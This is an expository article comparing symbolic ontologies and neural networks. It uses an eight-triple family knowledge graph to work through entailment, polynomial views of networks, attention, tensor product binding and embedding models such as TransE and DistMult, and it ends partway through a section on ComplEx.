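# Can deep networks represent ontologies? Neural and symbolic AI compared on relational knowledge and cognition

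## Triples, ontologies and networks: what the dispute is about

In computer science, an ontology is an explicit vocabulary of classes and relations, together with logical axioms that fix how they connect. Engineers use ontologies to give databases, websites and programs a common set of terms. A program called a reasoner can then work out what follows logically from the ontology. A deep neural network instead stores what it learns as a very large collection of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are deep networks that answer questions about people, places and how these relate, although nobody entered those relations as separate statements.

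Researchers have long disagreed about whether a network can hold the kind of knowledge an ontology holds. They call the ontology side of AI symbolic and the network side connectionist or sub-symbolic. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "hold" means, and a small example helps separate the two.

### A family in eight triples

RDF (Resource Description Framework) is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for writing knowledge as triples, which are statements of the form (subject, relation, object). The eight triples below describe a family in which Ruth is Tom's mother, Tom is Nina's father, and Vera is Tom's wife.

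| No. | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth | type | Mother |
| 2 | Ruth | parent of | Tom |
| 3 | Tom | parent of | Nina |
| 4 | Nina | child of | Tom |
| 5 | Tom | married to | Vera |
| 6 | Vera | married to | Tom |
| 7 | Mother | subclass of | Parent |
| 8 | parent of | inverse of | child of |

People also call such a set a knowledge graph, because it can be drawn as a graph with a node for each entity and a labelled arrow for each relation. In real RDF files the names are web-style addresses, so that two files about the same Ruth can use the same name for her.

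Triples 1 to 6 are facts about individuals. Triples 7 and 8 have the same form but are axioms, which are general statements about classes and relations. Triple 7 makes every mother a parent, including any mother added later. Triple 8 makes "child of" the reverse of "parent of" for every pair of people. In description logic, the family of logics behind the richer web ontologies, the facts form the ABox and the axioms form the TBox.

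Axioms earn their keep through rules. Two are enough here:

- Subclass rule: given (x, type, C) and (C, subclass of, D), add (x, type, D).
- Inverse rule: given (r, inverse of, s), add (y, s, x) for every (x, r, y), and add (y, r, x) for every (x, s, y).

On a first pass through the table, the subclass rule matches triples 1 and 7 and produces a ninth triple, (Ruth, type, Parent). The inverse rule matches triples 2 and 8 and produces a tenth, (Tom, child of, Ruth). It also matches triples 3 and 4, but these only produce each other. On a second pass, over all ten triples, the inverse rule turns the tenth back into triple 2, and the subclass rule produces nothing from the ninth because there is no class above Parent. This pass adds no new triples, so the procedure stops.

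The subclass rule belongs to RDFS, the W3C's simple language for hierarchies of classes and relations. The inverse rule belongs to OWL, its language for richer axioms. Hitzler, Rayan and colleagues, in *Deep Deductive Reasoning is a Hard Deep Learning Problem*, describe reasoning in RDFS in just this way: a reasoner applies 15 rules over and over until it has every consequence, and the resulting larger graph is the "completion" of the original. (The full RDFS rules would also add some housekeeping to the family, such as the triple that makes Mother a subclass of itself.)

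Logicians call the relation between the eight triples and the two new ones entailment. A set of statements K entails a statement F, written K ⊨ F, if F is true in every possible situation in which all of K is true. This strict standard excludes conclusions that any human reader would draw. The table does not entail that Tom is a Parent, because no axiom puts everyone who is the parent of someone into that class. RDFS can express such an axiom, but this ontology doesn't include it. The table also does not entail that Ruth is Nina's grandparent. That would require an axiom that chains "parent of" with itself, which RDFS cannot express but OWL 2, the current version of OWL, can. The marriage takes up two lines because no axiom makes "married to" symmetric.

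Richer axioms take more computing time to reason with. Reasoning in RDFS takes polynomial time in the size of the input. For OWL 2 DL, the main logical version of OWL 2, Hitzler and colleagues give the worst case as nondeterministic double exponential time, so no computer can solve the hardest cases unless the input is small.

If Ruth is renamed k7, Mother C4 and Parent C9, triples 1 and 7 become (k7, type, C4) and (C4, subclass of, C9). The subclass rule then yields (k7, type, C9), which is the ninth triple renamed. The rule depends only on whether the same symbol appears in the matching positions, so consistent renaming doesn't affect it. Only "type", "subclass of" and "inverse of" must keep their names, because the standards fix what they mean. Hitzler and colleagues treat this independence from names as a basic property of deduction that a network should ideally share. It allows the same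 reasoner to work on families, drugs or aircraft parts without any change. It also shows how little meaning an ontology can contain. The only facts about motherhood in this one are that mothers are parents and that Ruth is a mother.

Fixed meanings also make it safe to combine ontologies from different authors. Ora Lassila, who co-edited the original RDF specification, stresses in the interview *From the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2026) that because RDF has a formal semantics, one can merge two RDF graphs and predict the result with no extra engineering. If a second file contains the triple (Vera, type, Mother), loading it with the first is enough to establish that Vera is a Parent.

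### What a neural network does instead

A neural network takes in a vector, which is a list of numbers, and puts out another. In between are layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple bend, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. A unit with weights 0.4 and −0.1 and constant 0.3 turns the input (0.5, 2) into 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 = 0.3. For a whole layer one writes

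h = f(Wx + b),

where x is the input vector, W the table of weights, b the constants and f the bend. The output h is the input to the next layer. A "deep" network has many layers.

The weights start out random. For each training example, a single number, the loss, measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how the loss would change if each weight changed a little. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the procedure, using an enormous number of examples for a large model.

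Training a network on the family requires turning names into numbers. The simplest way is to give each person a position in a list, so that Ruth is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Tom is (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying such a vector by a table of weights picks out one column of the table. That column is the person's embedding, a learned vector that represents the person in the network. Relations can have embeddings too. Suppose the network should answer "Tom" when given "Ruth" and "parent of". Training adjusts the embeddings and all the other weights until it does, and names that require similar answers tend to end up with similar vectors. The trained network can then produce triple 2. The table of triples stores that triple on one line, but the network's answer depends on many weights at once, most of which also help produce other answers.

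Language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens, weighted by how relevant the network computes them to be. A small feed-forward network of the kind above then transforms the result. The last layer yields a probability for every token that could come next, and the system picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. *The role of symbolic knowledge at the dawn of AGI* (Raggett, 2024), a set of slides by a W3C veteran, summarizes the usual view that the first and last layers stay close to the words, the middle layers have more to do with meaning, and the connections encode knowledge in a distributed and opaque way. A transformer can get a fact from its weights, where training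 stored it, or from the prompt, which is the text the user supplies. A model can be good at using one of these sources and poor at using the other.

### The sceptical argument

Sceptics look at this machinery and see the wrong kind of thing. Set out as premises, their argument runs:

1. A trained network is a function from vectors of features to numbers, and training makes it approximate the pattern in its examples.
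2. An ontology is discrete and relational. It consists of distinct entities, relations with a direction, and axioms that hold without exception.
3. An approximate function of features has no parts that could serve as entities, relations or axioms. It can only reproduce cases, and there are far too many cases to train on.
4. So a network cannot hold entity-relation knowledge at scale.

The first two premises are fair descriptions, although some sceptics put the first more strongly and claim that a network is only a big polynomial. The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which often goes unstated and does not follow from the other two. A laptop running a reasoner is physically a mass of continuously varying voltages, yet it handles discrete symbols because its designers arranged for the voltages to behave like symbols. Nobody arranges the numbers in a trained network by hand, so mathematics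 and experiment have to establish whether training arranges them into something that works like entities and relations.

"At scale" also needs defining. Hitzler and colleagues note that knowledge bases in real use hold anywhere from hundreds to billions of statements. They distinguish three requirements: how large an input the network can take while staying accurate, how long it takes to train, and how fast it runs once trained. A network could run fast but lose accuracy on large inputs.

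Professional ontology builders debated this question on the W3C's semantic-web mailing list in the summer of 2019. Di Maio (2019) opened the July round by objecting to a survey article on planning for machine tools, which had listed neural networks as a form of knowledge representation. Diogo Patrão agreed with the objection, writing that a network compiles past data and so contains the same type of knowledge as a table of logarithms, whereas the infinite sum for calculating logarithms is another type of knowledge. In the family example, the table corresponds to a system that has memorised (Tom, child of, Ruth) as one more line, and the formula to a system that has the inverse axiom and can produce the line for any pair. The distinction is a good one, but it is a weaker argument about networks than it looks. Any finite part of that infinite sum, such as x − x²/2 + x³/3 for the logarithm of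 1 + x, is itself a polynomial that approximates a function, so approximating a function does not by itself make a network like the table.

Ławrynowicz (2019) answered Patrão that "of course" deep networks count as knowledge representation, and that they had long been known as the sub-symbolic kind. Di Maio replied the next day that semantics concerns meaning in language or logic, that sub-symbolic representation does not support logic, and that without logic a system cannot integrate its parts coherently: "A lump of neurons dont make a brain". But Di Maio also conceded that the two kinds of representation perhaps need to go together, and asked whether every sub-symbolic representation should have a symbolic counterpart.

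Others on the list took the network side more firmly. A month earlier, Waites (2019) had conceded that explicit knowledge is "almost entirely absent" from connectionist systems, and that with a logical system one can ask "why?" and step through a proof. But networks had begun to do work that once belonged to knowledge representation, and Waites suggested that building an ontology is itself a giant exercise in classification. Waites also offered a self-described wild conjecture that networks stand to logic roughly as discrete formulations of a problem in physics stand to continuous ones, with some kind of limit connecting them. Logic would then be an approximate but clear large-scale description of the network, except where reasons are vague and the limit does not hold. If something like this were right, the third premise would fail wherever the limit holds, because entities and axioms would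 describe the combined behaviour of the network's many small parts. On scale, Waites reached the opposite conclusion to the sceptics. Networks seemed to scale much better than hand-made logic, both in building the knowledge and in drawing inferences from it, though they made errors and their mapping was too opaque to explain itself.

Williams (2019) held that machine learning is "about equal to graph reasoning, but with far better training techniques", and thought that one could prove this "in some sense", but didn't say how. In a longer message, quoted by Di Maio on 29 July, Williams argued that networks that learn to play video games have plainly learned more than a lookup table, and that writing such a player in explicit logic would be hard. Williams also admitted that the structure networks infer is mostly opaque and usually shallow. Hitzler (2019) called both approaches mathematical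 models of cognition with "rather different features" and regretted the divide between the two communities. Raggett (2019) argued that the human brain shows that rich graph-like representations can somehow run on neurons, though nobody could yet explain how this works at scale.

These quick emails report no measurements. Walid Saba, a researcher on language understanding, made the sceptical case at more length in an essay for the online magazine The Gradient, *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding* (2021). Two of its arguments concern ontologies. One starts from the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small", in which "it" refers to the suitcase. If "small" is changed to "big", "it" refers to the trophy. An ontology could cover suitcases, bags and briefcases with one statement about containers, as triple 7 covers all mothers. According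 to Saba, data-driven systems have no such hierarchy of types, so they must learn each word separately and would need, by a rough calculation, about 40,000,000 variations of the sentence to learn the pattern.

The figure of 40,000,000 assumes that every word is unrelated to every other, an assumption that embeddings avoid. If "suitcase" and "briefcase" have similar vectors, whatever the network learns about one largely carries over to the other, without any axiom about containers. The figure is therefore a poor estimate for networks, though it is a fair warning about learners that only count words. A narrower point still holds, which is that similarity between vectors is a matter of degree, while "every mother is a parent" allows no exceptions.

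Saba's other argument concerns what logicians call intension. "Aristotle" and "the tutor of Alexander the Great" refer to the same man, but they are not always interchangeable, since somebody may wonder whether Aristotle was the tutor of Alexander without wondering whether Aristotle was Aristotle. Saba argues that networks lose this distinction because they work on numbers, which record only the value of an expression and not its structure. The claim about numbers is doubtful, because a transformer receives the two phrases as different sequences of tokens and computes different vectors for them, so it has at least the information it needs to tell them apart. OWL is stricter about identity than Saba would like. Once an OWL ontology contains the statement that two names denote the same individual, every triple about one holds of the other.

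By 2024 Saba had shifted to an objection that better performance would not answer. *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024) grants that the data-driven approach has made "unprecedented progress", but argues that a network cannot maintain a symbolic structure that preserves a map of what the computation meant, so its result cannot be explained by running the inference in reverse. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024), from the same summer, adds that the language models of the day fail at tasks that require them to manipulate symbolic variables. The x and C in the subclass rule are such variables, so this is a claim about rules that apply whatever names are filled in.

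Opinion on the other side has moved too. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) calls the maximalist positions sterile and argues that language models combine both ways of representing language. Raggett, who in 2019 wanted to join the two approaches, concluded by 2024 that machine learning beats hand-crafted knowledge, which is expensive to build and maintain, and predicted that handmade RDF ontologies would soon look like "a dusty relic of the past". Raggett kept one use for symbols, data exchange between businesses, because both parties need to be sure that they mean the same thing and everyday language is too loose for that. Two years later, Lassila gave ontologies a bigger role, arguing that language models should interpret human language, which they are good at, while the answers come from a source that people can audit and curate. One of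 Lassila's patents describes having a language model write out its implicit knowledge as a knowledge graph for this purpose.

### Five things that "capture" can mean

Much of this dispute is between people who expect different things from a network. The claim that a network captures the family ontology could mean any of the following.

1. Storing triples. The network gives back what it learned: asked whose parent Ruth is, it answers Tom. It should also reject (Tom, parent of, Ruth), which has the same words in the wrong order. A table does this perfectly, and Patrão's comparison allows networks this much.

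2. Answering queries. A query combines several triples: "Who has a child who is married to Vera?" The answer, Ruth, takes triple 2 and triple 5 together. Saba's essay has a harder case, a search for any retired BBC reporter who was based in an East European country during the Cold War. There the system must first work out what the question means, and a nearly right reading gives a wrong list.

3. Drawing entailments. Here the network has to get from the eight triples to the ninth and tenth, which nobody gave it. Hitzler and colleagues distinguish two versions of the task. In one, the network receives a candidate statement and decides whether it follows. In the other it must produce the consequences itself, which they expect to be harder. Either way it should also leave out what does not follow, such as (Tom, type, Parent), and a network that has read a great deal about families may find that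 difficult for the very reason that the statement is true.

4. Transferring rules to new names. The network meets k7, C4 and C9 for the first time and still concludes that k7 is a C9. A network might learn that Ruth is a parent, and that a thousand other mothers are, and fail here, because what it picked up was tied to the names in its training examples. Saba's complaint about variables belongs under this heading.

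5. Accepting a correction consistently. Suppose it turns out that Ruth is Tom's aunt. In the ontology, one deletes triple 2 and runs the rules again. The tenth triple, (Tom, child of, Ruth), is gone, and the facts about Nina and Vera stand as before. (Triple 1 stays as well, rightly or wrongly, until somebody removes it.) In a network there is no triple 2 to delete. One has to change weights that also serve other answers, and afterwards the network should no longer call Tom Ruth's child, in whatever words the question comes, while everything unrelated stays put. Lassila's demand for knowledge that people can audit and curate is mostly a demand for this.

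Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. A plain table of triples stores all eight but derives nothing from them. A language model given the eight triples in its prompt may derive the other two correctly without any fact about Ruth in its weights. A reasoner handles the third and fourth without error but cannot interpret the BBC question until somebody translates it into a formal query.

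## Neural networks as polynomials, and how vectors can express relations

The claim that a network is only a big polynomial has its fullest statement in a paper by researchers at the University of California, Davis, and Stanford University. Cheng, Matloff and colleagues (2019), in *Polynomial Regression as an Alternative to Neural Nets*, argue that networks are in essence polynomial regression, an old method that fits a formula such as

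β₀ + β₁u + β₂v + β₃u² + β₄uv + β₅v²

to data by choosing the coefficients β. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any one term, so this one has degree 2. The paper is about predicting things like wages and taxi times, and ontologies don't come into it. But if it is right, the sceptics have the first premise of their argument in its strong form, and it remains to ask whether a polynomial can represent relations.

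### Why each layer raises the degree

Suppose a network has two inputs, u and v, and its units use squaring, a(t) = t², as their activation function. One unit in the first layer could add the inputs and square the sum, which gives u² + 2uv + v². Another could square the difference, which gives u² − 2uv + v². Both polynomials have degree 2. A unit in the second layer could subtract the second output from the first, leaving 4uv, and square that to get 16u²v², which has degree 4. Weighting and adding never raise the degree, but each squaring doubles it, so a third layer reaches degree 8. For an activation tʳ and L tables of weights, *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) gives the degree as r to the power L − 1, since no activation follows the last table.

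A network with a polynomial activation computes a polynomial exactly. Fitting one is more restrictive than polynomial regression, which leaves every coefficient free, so Cheng and colleagues overstate the case when they call the two the same. One of their data sets describes songs by 90 features, and a polynomial of degree 8 in 90 features has about 157 billion coefficients. A network with a squaring activation and three layers of 50 units reaches degree 8 with fewer than 10,000 weights. Those weights determine all the coefficients, so the network can produce only a small fraction of the possible polynomials. This restriction makes high degrees practical, but it also means that facts about polynomials in general do not automatically apply to networks.

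### Smooth activations and ReLU

Practical networks rarely use squaring as an activation function. Cheng and colleagues point out that computers often calculate smooth activations such as tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, with a truncated Taylor series, which is a polynomial. They also appeal to the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, by which polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes.

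Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a mathematical framework to inform Neural Network modelling via Polynomial Regression*, note that this does not explicitly prove the equivalence, and they supply a formula for networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). They replace the activation with the start of its Taylor series, for example

tanh(x) ≈ x − x³/3 + 2x⁵/15 − 17x⁷/315,

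then multiply everything out and read the polynomial's coefficients off the network's weights. At x = 0.5 the series and the true value agree to four decimal places. At x = 2 the series gives −3.31 and the true value is 0.96. Their simulations show the same pattern. The polynomial's predictions are almost identical to the network's as long as the sums that enter the hidden units stay near zero, and go wrong when many of them don't. In *NN2Poly* (2021) the same group extended the method to deep networks, but had to constrain the weights during training to make it practical.

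ReLU, the activation max(0, t), fits the description less well. Cheng and colleagues say that a ReLU network computes a piecewise polynomial of higher and higher degree. In fact the degree stays at 1, because straight pieces fed into straight pieces give straight pieces, and it is the number of pieces that grows. Two ReLU units can form the tent

T(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding T into a copy of itself gives two tents, with four straight pieces, and a third copy gives eight. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) credits Montúfar with the general result that the number of such pieces can grow exponentially with depth.

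The difference matters at the edges of the data, where high-degree polynomials rise or fall steeply. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) found that the predictions of ReLU networks instead become straight lines almost immediately outside the training range. The paper proves this for two-layer networks under idealised training conditions. This finding contradicts Cheng and colleagues' inference that networks must behave like high-degree polynomials there, more so with each layer. One of their own experiments, which predicted athletes' final ranks in a fitness competition on a scale from 0 to 1, is also evidence against the inference. A polynomial of degree 4 had a typical error of 87, while a small ReLU network had an error of 0.08.

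Their other evidence is mixed. Polynomials of degree 1 or 2 often beat the networks they tried, for instance scoring 90% against 78% at recognising letters from 16 measurements. Such polynomials may be useful for small tables of data, but the networks were tiny by current standards. They also predicted that the outputs of later layers would become more redundant, as the terms of high-degree polynomials do, and found this in networks trained on handwritten digits. The largest rise was in the final layer, but it probably has a simpler cause there. The ten class probabilities must add up to 1, so any nine of them determine the tenth.

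### Attention multiplies and then divides

Cheng and colleagues limit their argument to general feedforward networks and set aside specialised designs, including the recurrent networks then common for text. A transformer contains feed-forward layers, which the argument covers to the extent just described. It also contains attention, which works differently. In the notation of Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention*, slightly simplified, the new vector for token i is

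yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ V xⱼ, with scores sᵢⱼ = (K xⱼ) · (Q xᵢ).

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the tokens' current vectors, and Q, K and V are tables of weights. Each score comes from multiplying the two tokens' vectors together. Softmax then turns the scores into the mixing weights wᵢⱼ. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Two tokens with scores 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27.

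Alexandr and colleagues show that without softmax, each output of a single attention layer is exactly a polynomial of degree 3 in the inputs. Each term multiplies two numbers from token j by one from token i, so the layer relates tokens in pairs and never multiplies numbers from three different tokens together.

With softmax, attention is generally no longer a polynomial. Roheda, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold*, prove that if a softmax attention layer agrees with a polynomial on any open region, however small, the layer is affine (a linear function plus a constant). A simpler argument covers the case where the two agree everywhere. Doubling all the inputs multiplies a cubic term by eight, but attention outputs a weighted average of the vectors V xⱼ, which only double. A polynomial that grows no faster than linearly must be affine. Roheda and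 colleagues add that a transformer can still approximate the polynomials it cannot represent exactly.

Engineers working on privacy have partly tested how much the discrepancy matters in practice. Some encryption schemes let a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers but do little else, so a language model that runs on encrypted text has to be a polynomial. *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) found that the conversion raised perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text, from 18.98 to 19.89 in a six-layer model and from 16.89 to 18.91 in a twelve-layer one. *Power-Softmax* (2024) scaled up to 1.4 billion parameters and reports polynomial models that can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Since these polynomials still work as language models, calling a network "only a big polynomial" requires a separate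 argument for the "only".

### What universal approximation promises

Defenders of networks often answer with a universal approximation theorem. In the version by Cybenko that *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) present, one picks a continuous function f on a closed and bounded set K of input vectors, and a tolerance ε > 0. Then there is a network with one hidden layer of N units,

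φ(x) = b + Σₖ vₖ σ(wₖ · x + bₖ),

that stays within ε of f(x) for every x in K. Cybenko's proof was for S-shaped activations σ. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, found where the boundary lies: under mild conditions, the theorem holds for every activation that is not a polynomial. Polynomial activations fail because they cap the degree. One hidden layer of squares yields quadratics and nothing else, however wide it is. The cap disappears if one may add layers or, as Finkel and colleagues note, if the degree of the activation may vary.

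The theorem does not give the size of N, which may be enormous, or guarantee that training will find the right weights. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) studies classes of functions that networks can approximate well. It proves that no algorithm that sees the function only at sample points, as ordinary training does, can match the rates of accuracy that the best networks achieve in theory.

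The theorem also does not cover inputs outside K, where a network's behavior depends on its design. ReLU networks continue in straight lines. According to the survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), networks that multiply their inputs can continue some curved functions correctly. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a network using GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, that diverges on both sides, although a single GELU unit flattens out on one side and grows on the other. In the family example, a vector for a new person may lie outside K, in which case the theorem does not guarantee a correct answer about that person's parents.

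Some sceptics accept this and now object on different grounds. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) grants that the theorem shows "representational capacity is not the bottleneck", but argues that nobody has shown that a network can learn the right function for a complex system, or that anyone could specify that function.

### The binding problem

A more specific worry is that vectors are the wrong format for recording who did what to whom. The easiest way to represent a sentence is to add up the vectors of its words. If cats = (1, 2), chase = (0, 5) and dogs = (3, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both come to (4, 8). McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use this pair of sentences to point out a gap in much research on the insides of networks, which treats a network's vector as a sum of vectors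 for separate concepts. Adding vectors would also give 4 − 7 the same vector as 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" the same vector as "if Q, then P".

Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with fruit. If a network has one feature each for red, green, apple and pear, then a red apple next to a green pear activates all four, and so does a green apple next to a red pear. They argue that the binding problem is the root cause of networks' poor generalisation. In an ordinary network, the architecture and weights largely determine which pieces of information are combined, and both are fixed after training, so the network cannot form new combinations as a new situation requires. This is a good objection to plain feedforward networks, but it has less force against attention,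 which computes new mixing weights for every input.

One solution is to use a separate vector for each combination, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that language models do this, since they would need an independent vector for every pairing of a word with a position. Another solution is to reserve a block of units for each position. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English, had one block for each of seven neighbouring letters. Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) presents a general scheme that includes these blocks as a special case. The work began as a reply to the philosophers Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had argued that networks cannot represent structure adequately.

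### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky's scheme, the tensor product representation, describes a structure as a set of fillers in roles. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. To bind a filler to its role, one multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which gives a grid of products written f ⊗ r. One then adds the grids for all the bindings.

Two dimensions are enough for an example if the roles include the verb, as in "chaser" and "chased". Let cats = (1, 2) and dogs = (3, 1) as before, with chaser = (1, 0) and chased = (1, 1). In the table, a slash separates the two rows of each grid.

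| Sentence | Filler ⊗ chaser | Filler ⊗ chased | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | 1 0 / 2 0 | 3 3 / 1 1 | 4 3 / 3 1 |
| dogs chase cats | 3 0 / 1 0 | 1 1 / 2 2 | 4 1 / 3 2 |

The first column of both sums is (4, 3), which is cats plus dogs. The second column is (3, 1) in one sum and (1, 2) in the other, which distinguishes the two sentences.

Getting a filler back out is called unbinding. For each role one needs a vector whose dot product (multiply matching entries, then add) is 1 with that role and 0 with the other. For "chaser" this is (1, −1), because (1, 0) · (1, −1) = 1 and (1, 1) · (1, −1) = 0. Taking its dot product with each row of the first sentence's grid gives

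4 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = 1 and 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2,

which is (1, 2), or cats. The same vector applied to the second sentence gives (4 − 1, 3 − 2) = (3, 1), or dogs. The unbinding vector for "chased" is (0, 1), and it picks out the second column.

Smolensky proves that unbinding is exact whenever each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two-dimensional space can hold only two such vectors, so a separate role for the verb would need a third dimension. Unbinding with the role vector itself is a shortcut that can mix in other fillers. Using (1, 0) on the first sentence returns (4, 3), an equal mixture of cats and dogs. Smolensky calls this effect intrusion. It vanishes when the role vectors are at right angles and grows as they become more alike.

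A polynomial can compute all of this. Every number in the grids is a sum of products of two inputs, and unbinding with a fixed vector is just a weighted sum. The network of squares from earlier can compute the products exactly, since (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. However, the grids can be large. Fillers of 1,000 numbers and roles of 100 numbers make a grid of 100,000. Whether trained networks do anything similar has to be tested empirically, but McCoy and colleagues report that vectors inside several large language models closely match this form.

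### A knowledge graph as a cubic polynomial

Storing many facts together brings back a version of the binding problem. Two triples from the family, (Ruth, parent of, Tom) and (Tom, parent of, Nina), can be stored by binding each person to the role of parent or child and adding the results. The sum records that Ruth and Tom are parents and that Tom and Nina are children, but not who is whose parent. It would be the same if Ruth were Nina's parent and Tom were his own. Smolensky describes this confusion for pairs of letters and avoids it by using one member of each pair to define the other's role.

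*Tensor Logic* (Domingos, 2025) applies the same idea to databases. It multiplies the two people's vectors directly and stores Ruth ⊗ Tom + Tom ⊗ Nina. To check whether Ruth is Tom's parent, one multiplies the stored grid by both names' vectors and adds up the results. With random vectors of length 1, the answer is close to 1 for pairs in the relation and close to 0 for others, and the error shrinks as the vectors gain dimensions. In the simpler case of a set of N items stored as a sum of D-dimensional vectors, Domingos gives the typical error as √(N/D). With 100 items and 10,000 dimensions, the error is about 0.1, so a cut-off at ½ almost never misclassifies an item.

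Rules can take this form too. If Pₓᵧ is 1 when x is a parent of y and 0 otherwise, then the sum over y of Pₓᵧ Pᵧ𝓏 counts the people who link x to z as grandparent and grandchild. In the family, only Tom forms such a link, between Ruth and Nina. A step function that turns every positive count into 1 completes the rule. *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) used operations of this kind to reproduce a whole chain of deductions exactly, by repeating a rule until it yielded nothing new. Results with embeddings were much less exact. On FB15k-237, a standard test graph, the method scored 0.31 at predicting missing triples, on a measure where 1 means the right answer always comes first.

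Relations can have vectors of their own. A knowledge graph embedding gives subject, relation and object the vectors s, r and o and computes a score for the triple, and one of the simplest formulas in use is

score(s, r, o) = Σᵢ sᵢ rᵢ oᵢ.

Each term multiplies three inputs, so this is a polynomial of degree 3. A network whose hidden units square their inputs can compute it exactly with two hidden layers. The first layer forms the products sᵢrᵢ and passes on oᵢ, using (oᵢ + 1)² − (oᵢ − 1)² = 4oᵢ. The second multiplies each product by oᵢ.

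This particular formula has a serious defect. Swapping s and o leaves the score unchanged, so Ruth is Tom's parent exactly as much as Tom is Ruth's. The fault lies in the choice of terms and not in the degree. The general cubic

Σᵢⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ sᵢ rⱼ oₖ

also includes terms that multiply different positions, and these can tell the two directions apart. Suppose that every entity and every relation has a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and set Tᵢⱼₖ to 1 for each triple in the graph and to 0 otherwise. The cubic then gives exactly 1 for every triple in the family table and exactly 0 for everything else.

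A polynomial can therefore represent relations in principle, so the third premise of the sceptical argument fails in its general form. But this cubic is only the table of triples in another notation. With a million entities and a thousand relations, it would have 10¹⁵ coefficients, nearly all of them zero. It also gives 0 to (Tom, child of, Ruth), which the family's axioms entail, until somebody enters that triple. Shorter, learned vectors save space by making entities share numbers, and this sharing can also give a high score to a triple that nobody entered. The degree of the polynomial does not determine how short the vectors can be before true and false triples become confused, whether training finds good vectors, or whether the scores for new triples are correct.

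## Mathematical limits on embedding a knowledge graph

The knowledge graph embedding model DistMult uses the formula Σᵢ sᵢrᵢoᵢ, which gives (Ruth, parent of, Tom) and (Tom, parent of, Ruth) the same score. Most real knowledge graphs lack many true triples, and engineers train such models to fill these gaps. Training pushes the scores of triples in the graph above those of corrupted triples, in which a random entity has replaced the subject or the object. To answer the query (Ruth, parent of, ?), the model scores every entity as a possible object and ranks them. Researchers usually report the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on triples held back from training. A right answer counts 1 in first place, ½ in second and ⅓ in third, and the MRR is the average.

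The form of an embedding model's score function and the number of dimensions in its vectors limit what the model can express, whatever the training data.

### Four score functions

TransE, from 2013, treats a relation as a shift. Its score is

−‖s + r − o‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v. The best possible score is 0, and a triple reaches it when s + r = o. If adding the vector for "parent of" to Ruth's vector gives Tom's, then subtracting it from Tom's gives Ruth's, so "child of" can be −r. Two steps add up, so "grandparent of" can be 2r. Marriage causes trouble. From Tom + r = Vera and Vera + r = Tom it follows that 2r = 0, so r is zero and the spouses share one vector. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, point out that every symmetric relation in TransE pushes its entities together in this way.

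Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014) introduced DistMult in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*. Its score ignores the order of subject and object, so it models every relation as symmetric. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model has trouble distinguishing a relation from its inverse. Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst (2017), in *Knowledge Base Completion*, call the assumption that all relations are symmetric "clearly unrealistic".

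Sun and colleagues explain why DistMult still often does well. It gives (Obama, nationality, USA) and (USA, nationality, Obama) the same score, but a country cannot have a nationality, so the second triple is easy to rule out. Most relations in FB15k, a sample of the Freebase knowledge graph, connect different types of entity like this, and DistMult reached an MRR of 0.798 on it. In WN18, a graph of English words, nearly all the entities are of one type. DistMult scored 0.797 on it, while another model, ComplEx, scored 0.941.

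ComplEx is the work of Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*. They kept DistMult's formula but used complex numbers, which have the form a + bi with i² = −1. The conjugate of a + bi is a − bi, written with a bar, and Re stands for the real part a. The score is

Re(Σᵢ sᵢ rᵢ ōᵢ).

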